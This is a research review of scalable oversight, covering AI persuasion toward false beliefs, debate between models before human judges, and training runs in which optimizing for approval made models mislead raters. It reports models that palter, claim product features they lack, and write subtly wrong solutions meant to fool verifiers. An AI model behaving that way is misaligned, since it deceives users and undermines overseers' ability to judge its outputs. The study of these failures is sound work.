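Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o changed beliefs by about the same amount on average whether it argued for or against a theory. Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so this agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, who found almost no truth advantage among unsure people. However, in the first study, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far.

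It isn't clear whether misleading arguments win more approval. In the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and in the first study they also came to trust AI more after hearing the pro-conspiracy arguments. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, leaving out conversations in which the model had not argued its assigned side, they found that participants rated the models that argued against conspiracies more favourably.

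Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracies by almost two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. If the other conversations account for the rest of the average change in belief, they raised belief by about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard model. By this estimate, weaker arguments caused a little over half of the drop in its ability to promote conspiracies, and the model arguing the other side caused the rest.

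Mostly true claims can still mislead. Under the instruction, only 5.9% of claims were false, yet belief in the theories rose. In all three GPT-4o studies, even the most accurate quarter of conversations increased belief by 5 to 12 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which models choose suggestive facts and leave out context. Paltering was very rare in the conversations that Jones and colleagues coded, probably because a false answer to a physics question is harder to defend with true statements alone than a conspiracy theory is.

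Two results are more encouraging. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims from the first study, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, though the researchers measured this immediately and had told participants that the model had misled them. The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 points. After arguments for it, the share rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite significant, and there was no significant change with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, but raters don't vote in public.

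### Whether the truth or the model explains the advantage

Arguments for true claims could succeed more often because people notice errors in arguments for false ones, or because models argue less well for false claims. Only the first would protect a rater from a model that is wrong by mistake, since nothing would lead that model to give up its answer.

Results can depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last conspiracy study, was instructed to promote conspiracy theories but tried to in only 21.4% of conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. An experiment that measured only belief would have found a very large truth advantage, almost all of it due to the model's refusal to follow instructions.

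Concessions, which almost always came when the assigned answer was false, had a smaller effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When the researchers removed the 12 conversations with concessions from the pooled 677, success with false answers rose from 71% to 73%, and the truth advantage narrowly lost statistical significance. The link between the advantage and people's confidence became stronger, which suggests that concessions do not explain that link. Removing these conversations may overcorrect, because a model might concede when a participant argues well.

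The true answer was also the one the model would have given if nobody had assigned it a side. Jones and colleagues point out that models may argue better for answers they are biased towards. If so, the advantage of true answers would disappear on questions that a model gets wrong by itself, which are the ones that matter most to a rater. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the human advisers defended true answers successfully even when they had first chosen the false one.

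The choice of questions can raise or lower the advantage of true claims. Jones and colleagues deliberately picked puzzles that mislead intuition, and on some of them the false answer was easier to defend. One was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, which is true but hard to believe. Their confident participants were wrong almost half the time, whereas the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study mostly started out right. A truth advantage measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to another set unless researchers also report how much people knew beforehand.

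The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology students at one American university, who may have had little reason to think hard. Paying people for right answers doesn't remove the problem, because a deceptive Claude still lowered accuracy by 15 points among quiz takers who earned more for them. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. In the conspiracy studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

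In all of these experiments, researchers told the models which side to take, and most of the models were allowed to lie. A model trained on raters' approval receives no such instruction. Its wrong answers may be more convincing because it gives them on questions where a plausible case is available. It probably also makes more mistakes on questions that people find hard, where participants showed little or no truth advantage. On the other hand, a rater can compare several answers or take longer than five minutes, and nobody in these experiments heard an opponent challenge the adviser's claims.

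## Debates between two models before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate, because an opponent can point out errors that a person would not have found alone. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

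### Settling a question the judge cannot answer

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the first model has to split it again, and after about 20 rounds the two models disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number, and the model that gave the false total loses.

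A theorem in the paper generalizes the example. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. A judge who sees one answer and no debate can settle only questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models won't argue perfectly. In their only experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

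### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knows which half contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose error nobody could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number known to have prime factors, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater trying to deny that it has any picks a number X and claims that no factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge. In ordinary language, the debater can instead choose a sub-claim that would support the answer and that has about an even chance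 of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, then either the sub-claim is false or it doesn't support the answer, and neither debater knows which. Repeating this many times produces a long argument with a few flaws in unknown places. If there is one flaw in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are correct, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that a correct one must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish an answer only if the argument for it is short enough to search for errors or still holds if a few steps are wrong.

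*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that misleading arguments might let a compelling lie win on questions such as which immigration policy is better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later theory that tries to limit how much the debaters need to compute. One approach, doubly-efficient debate, gives both debaters limited computing power and the judge even less. Another, from 2025, has one model break the problem into parts while the other estimates how likely each part is to be right. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the 2025 result as an analysis of when debate stays sound despite hidden flaws, so the result doesn't remove the problem in general. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 theoretical result that consistent errors by judges could let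 dishonest debaters win.

### Judges who have not read the story

Researchers testing debate need questions with known answers and a judge who knows less than the debaters. Many use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Two debaters can read the story. One defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and the judge chooses between them.

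Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones.

The earliest experiments found that debate didn't help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and added short quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds and could search the story. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same on the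 other questions. Judges were slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of rebuttals, allowed up to five minutes per judgment, and let judges decline to answer. Judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% when they saw only quotations. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% when they saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments, judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than judges in later experiments did.

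Michael and colleagues showed the judge only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted and the software confirmed as genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only models as debaters and advisers, with a similar check on quotations. In their main results, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

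| Debaters or adviser | Judges | No arguments | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human advisers who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of judges' mistakes with a human adviser, the adviser was defending a wrong answer and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to quote. In human debates, judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which better debaters would do less often.

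GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer alone and only 74% when it defended the right one, so an opponent could add little. Michael and colleagues collected debates for months before they introduced the lone adviser, and the participants changed over that time, which may have affected the comparison. They also told judges the right answer after every session. Khan and colleagues gave no such feedback during their main test and still found a 10-point advantage for debate. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

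### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive advisers hurt

Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness by changing the underlying model and the number of versions they chose each argument from. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser did. The researchers measured these trends only with model judges, and their human judges saw only the highly optimized arguments.

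A simple calculation shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose each argument has a strength, and a judge accepts a lone adviser's answer with probability σ(strength). In a debate, the judge picks the right answer with probability σ(strength of the right argument − strength of the wrong one). Reward models use the second formula for preference votes. The strengths in the table are invented.

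| Selection for persuasiveness | Strength, right argument | Strength, wrong argument | Right answers accepted from lone adviser | Wrong answers accepted from lone adviser | Accuracy, lone adviser | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 60% | 73% |
| Strong | 3.0 | 1.6 | 95% | 83% | 56% | 80% |

Selecting for more persuasive arguments strengthens both sides of a debate, but it strengthens the correct side more. Accuracy rises because the judge's decision depends only on the difference between the two arguments. With a lone adviser, the judge already accepts most right answers, so greater persuasiveness mostly leads the judge to accept more wrong ones. If the adviser always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%, because the adviser is wrong half of the time. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth in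 one-sided persuasion may shrink as models argue better.

Khan and colleagues got worse results with the lone adviser, because selection made its wrong arguments more persuasive by a larger margin than its right ones. They suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the wrong ones. In debates, the side defending the right answer gained a larger advantage as the debaters became more persuasive. Arguing for the truth was easier, at least when both sides could quote the same story.

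Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when shown only quotations and least accurate when shown only arguments. The arguments let the debater defending the wrong answer explain away the evidence. Model judges also favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, so the researchers limited how long arguments could be.

### Model judges and questions without a hidden text

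A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information but can reason as well as anyone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of gaps between debaters and judges, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser on every kind of task. But where there was no hidden text, they did about as well answering without help, and the weakest judge did better without it. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy only modestly. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models needed training in how to judge a debate.

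The researchers also tested an adviser that defends the answer it believes to be right, as a model trained on approval usually would. Weak judges followed the adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Its own wrong answers misled judges more than wrong answers the researchers had assigned, probably because models make mistakes on harder questions. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected its right answers somewhat more often.

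### Contested claims and recent experiments

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no prior opinion about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged a claim, talked with one or two GPT-4o advisers that cited reference sources, and judged it again.

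Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for sceptics and people with mainstream views. A lone adviser barely changed average accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but accuracy rose among sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3% and fell among people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%. In the session counts, judges' agreement with the right answer rose from 62% to 84% when the lone adviser defended it, and their agreement with the wrong answer rose from 39% to 63% when the adviser defended that instead. The adviser therefore persuaded people about as much either way, and the gap between agreement with right and wrong answers narrowed slightly, from 23 points to 21. Half of the people who started out right gave up their answer when a lone adviser argued against it.

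Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text and with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, and aimed for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters could not show the judge verified quotations. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a lone adviser.

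The evidence from this experiment is weaker than the abstract suggests. The percentages fit groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Accuracy on a related question that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Debate helped weaker model judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

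Groups of judges also had mixed results. Weighted voting by human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when copies of the same model discussed a debate, minority judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong answer, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident.

Researchers have also started to train models by debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker model judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, models trained by debate exploited the reward less than models trained in the ordinary way on a model judge's feedback.

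### How far the results carry over to ordinary raters

Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Verification confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text. The judge still needs an opponent to show when a genuine quotation doesn't support the claim. That mismatch was the most common fault Seo and colleagues found in the citations of search-based models.

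Reading tasks may also be a poor model of the questions that raters find hardest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a choice between hiding a text from the judge and using a weak model as the judge. Hiding the text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, which may make judging too easy, while a weak model may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Carro and colleagues used human judges and no hidden text, which is closer to the situation of a rater who lacks expertise, and their judges were still far from reliable after a debate.

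*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who reads one answer from one model is in the position of the judge with a lone adviser. The gains from debate don't apply to that person. The losses with a lone adviser may overstate the harm, because the experiments made the adviser wrong half the time and most models are right more often on ordinary questions. If the COVID-19 adviser had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have judged about 75% of the claims correctly, compared with 61% before the conversation. They would still have accepted 63% of its wrong answers.

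Raters who compare two answers come closer to judging a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested a setup between a single adviser and a debate, in which the judge reads a separate argument for each answer and neither argument responds to the other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two separate arguments and 65.7% with a debate, so more than half of the gain came from seeing both sides. In that experiment, though, one of the two answers was always right. In a preference vote, two answers from the same model may contain the same mistake, and comparing them then gives the rater no reason to doubt either.

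## Training runs that compare a model before and after optimization for approval

In most experiments so far, researchers gave a model an answer to defend or compared models that differ in many ways at once. To find out whether training for approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, they have to compare the same model before and after that training. Training a second copy in the same way on a different reward also helps, because any training changes a model. If only the copy trained for approval misleads raters more often than before, the approval reward is the likely cause.

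### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues made this comparison with human raters to look for what they call unintended sophistry, which is misleading behaviour that nobody designed the training to produce.

The reading task used QuALITY questions, which also appear in many debate experiments. The model saw the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, chose between them and argued for its choice. The researchers started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and first taught it to imitate 531 answers with arguments from the debates that Michael and colleagues collected. For programming, they started from Deepseek-Coder-7B, taught it to imitate 2,148 reference programs, and gave it problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

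They then trained the models with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three reward signals. For reading, they used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 judgments that people made, without a time limit, of arguments about the same kind of question. The general one learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward came from the rule that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests.

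The researchers hired 45 freelancers to judge the reading answers and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping people who often agreed blindly with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer, although the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test inputs. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer. They rated their confidence that the answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Each comparison used 250 questions.

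| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

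These figures also show which answers gained the extra approval. Let a be the model's accuracy, T the approval rate for right answers and F the false positive rate. Approval is then a × T + (1 − a) × F, and the raters' error rate is a × (1 − T) + (1 − a) × F. If training leaves accuracy unchanged,

change in approval − change in error rate = 2 × a × change in T.

In programming, the left side is 14.3 − 14.4, or almost zero, so raters approved right programs about as often as before, and all the extra approval went to wrong ones. With the general reward model, the left side is 2.0 points, so approval of right answers rose slightly. With the task-specific one, it is −9.6 points, so raters approved right answers less often than before. These results are approximate because accuracy rose slightly. They are close to the earlier example in which polish raises approval only for wrong answers.

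The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reading task has just two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer to these questions. The rise of about 24 points therefore comes entirely from how the model argued for that answer. The general reward model was trained on votes about all kinds of requests, yet it produced nearly the same rise as the reward model trained on arguments about stories.

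Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and tested them a little more. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors judging the trained model, depending on the task and reward. Raters who accepted its wrong reading answers were also more often completely confident. In programming, the increase was mainly in verdicts given with 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard.

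### The same training with a reward for correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved this time, so the models were capable of learning the tasks and the training algorithm worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. Raters became more confident and better calibrated about the programs, though they were often unsure about the reading answers.

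This control is the best evidence that the reward caused the misleading answers. The control and the approval-trained models had the same starting point and algorithm, so reinforcement learning by itself can't explain the difference. But the control for reading made the reward depend on the truth instead of the argument, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the reward depended on both.

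### Limits of the reading and programming results

The researchers' sampling method complicates the approval and error rates. They first drew 200 questions on which the two versions were either both right or both wrong, with equal numbers of each. They later added 50 on which only one version was right, and weighted the verdicts to match the full set of questions. The false positive rates don't depend on these weights, but each is based on only about 100 wrong answers. Even so, a difference of 18 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for programming is weaker because there were only ten raters, and the test across raters was barely significant (p = 0.049).

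The starting model for the reading task had already been trained to argue by imitating debaters, so the experiment measures what training for approval added to that ability. It can't show how much of the model's persuasiveness came from imitation, or whether a model that had never seen such arguments would learn to mislead as quickly. The example answers used to instruction-tune commercial assistants usually aren't one-sided arguments.

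The programming reward imitated these raters' verdicts fairly well, though it didn't come from people. It represents raters who test a few easy inputs. Raters with better tests or automatic testing tools might have caught the errors in many of the same programs.

Both models were also small. A larger model would probably get fewer of these questions wrong, but it might defend its wrong answers better. The researchers didn't vary the raters' skill or time, and asked them only whether an answer was right. Raters who gave detailed feedback on each part of an answer might be harder to mislead.

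### A shopping assistant that aims to please

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants whose customers couldn't check what they were told. In its simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products and insists on one feature, such as an 8K screen, but only the assistant can see the table of features. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,000 comparisons, each between two conversations.

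All of this feedback came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the preferred conversation. The researchers call the method RLHF because it follows the same steps, but it trains on a model judge's approval rather than people's.

A score called true utility measures how well the customer did. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest vacuum cleaner with the right filter costs $302, buying it scores 1, and buying a suitable one for $363 scores 0.83. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average true utility fell below zero, meaning they would have done better on average to buy nothing.

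*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then examined what these assistants had learned to tell customers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

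| What the assistant's table contained | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Before training, Llama 3 was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when the product lacked it. After training, the gap was 30 points. Customers could therefore rely much less on the model's claim that a product had the feature.

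The model probably still represented the facts internally. The researchers asked it directly whether a product had the feature and measured the probability it gave to "yes". Its claims had drifted from those probabilities more than the probabilities had drifted from the truth. The researchers admit that such probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model represents internally.

### More vague wording, fewer admissions of ignorance

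A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also looked for four kinds of misleading language in the shopping conversations. All four became more common after training. The paper reports the increases in percent, apparently meaning percentage points.

| Kind of language | Increase after training |
|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 |
| Empty rhetoric (fluent wording without substance) | 39.8 |
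| Weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some") | 26.8 |

Training for approval made the assistant vaguer as well as bolder. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. Before training, the assistant recommended the $302 model, which had one. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement", although its information about that model didn't specify the type of filter. The "may" is accurate, but it encourages the customer without revealing that the information is missing. When the table had no information about the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 conveyed this in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. A count of hedging words would have missed this change, because misleading hedges became more common as useful ones became rarer.

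Paltering may be easier for a sales assistant than for the advisers that Jones and colleagues studied, because the assistant can truthfully mention a product's many attractive features instead of the missing one. Paltering also became more harmful after training. In a regression on the customers' results, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 in true utility before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than any other kind of misleading language.

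The counts of misleading language are less certain than the counts of false claims, because people often disagree about what is misleading. When Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 participants to label 30 conversations, with ten people for each label, agreement was poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The model judge's labels agreed with the majority's with a kappa of 0.80 on unverified claims, but only 0.39 on paltering and 0.21 on weasel words. These checks also used answers from a separate set of 2,400 scenarios, not the shopping conversations.

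This weakness affects the false claims about features less. A model judge classified those too, but it only had to decide whether the assistant had said a product had a feature, and the researchers knew the right answer.

The four kinds of language rose by about 8 to 10 points on the separate set of scenarios, which involved assistants in 100 other roles. The model had trained only on shopping, so some of the increase carried over to other subjects, but most of it didn't.

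### Approval before and after the customer learns the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also trained the assistant in the same shop, but the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving its preference. A model simulated this outcome from the product information, so the assistant couldn't improve it by describing the product more attractively. With this feedback, true utility rose during training instead of falling.

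They then tested both trained versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each participant looked for a product with a required feature, asked the assistant about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the product. Returning it counted as regret.

| Feedback during training | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Regret |
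|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two assistants almost equally. A developer who collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Only the honest assistant's ratings were correlated with how well the customer had done.

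The trial used only ten scenarios with prepared answers and didn't include the untrained model. It therefore shows that real people are satisfied with the answers a simulated customer had rewarded, but it can't show that human feedback would have trained the assistant to deceive as strongly as the simulated feedback did. The simulated part of the experiment shows that training on a judge's approval doesn't have to produce deception, though it did here when the judge gave approval without knowing whether the assistant had told the truth.

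### A model trained to be wrong and convincing

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately rewarded models for writing convincing solutions, both correct and wrong. They used models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

In each round of training, the researchers first taught a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, which was randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role. The helpful prover received the highest reward for a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for a wrong solution that did. A convincing solution never made up for the wrong kind of answer, so a helpful prover could not gain by defending an error. The next verifier trained on solutions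 from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. When people with limited time checked the solutions, their accuracy rose over training for the helpful prover's solutions and fell for the sneaky prover's. Training did not use human verdicts, yet errors that were hard for a small model to find were also hard for people to find. A model that learns to fool a model judge may therefore also learn to fool people.

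The experiment also included a prover trained only for correct answers. It solved the most problems, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people found them hard to check. The table compares these rewards with those Wen and colleagues used for reading.

| Reward | Experiment | Effect on human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a learned reward model | Wen and colleagues, reading | Approved more wrong answers |
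| Correctness | Wen and colleagues, reading | Often unsure; false positive rate rose much less |
| Correctness | Kirchner and colleagues | Found solutions hard to check |
| Correctness, then convincing a verifier | Kirchner and colleagues, helpful role | Judged solutions more accurately |
| Error, then convincing a verifier | Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky role | Judged solutions less accurately |

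A reward for being convincing helped raters when it applied only to correct answers. Restricting it this way required an answer key, which developers don't have for the open-ended questions on which they most need human judgment. The helpful prover was also less accurate. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. The paper suggests having one model find the solution and another rewrite it in a form that is easy to check, and it reports that this removes the loss in accuracy.

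### Larger models and political persuasion

All the models in the reading and shopping experiments had seven or eight billion parameters. A study of political persuasion provides evidence on larger models, though its reward was a change of opinion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. They measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between these people and others who had no such conversation.

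The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the talking model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. Like RLHF, this method favours replies that the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't change the talking model.

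They applied both methods to the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table gives the average effects for the two sizes together.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

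Selecting for persuasion made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitating persuasive conversations improved their accuracy but did not make them more persuasive. The reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from.

Inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Persuasive models made more checkable claims, and in the Llama models the reward model added about one per conversation. When the researchers told the largest Llama to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it didn't persuade people more. Once they took the total number of claims into account, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others. This suggests that optimizing a model to persuade leads it to make more claims and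 makes those claims somewhat less accurate.

A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o showed a much larger loss of accuracy. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. They couldn't see what that training involved, so the comparison can't show that optimizing for approval caused the difference. A search-enabled model rated the accuracy of all these claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

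The study shows that choosing a 405-billion-parameter model's outputs for their effect on people can lower its accuracy. But it measures persuasion instead of raters' approval, and people who change their minds don't necessarily approve of the model that persuaded them. It also has no right answers to its political questions.

### Training for a warm style without any approval

A model can also become less accurate when developers change only its style. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models, including Llama 8B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026.

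The warm models made more errors on all four tests, which covered factual knowledge, medical knowledge and resistance to false claims. Their error rates were higher by 7.4 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. (The abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness.

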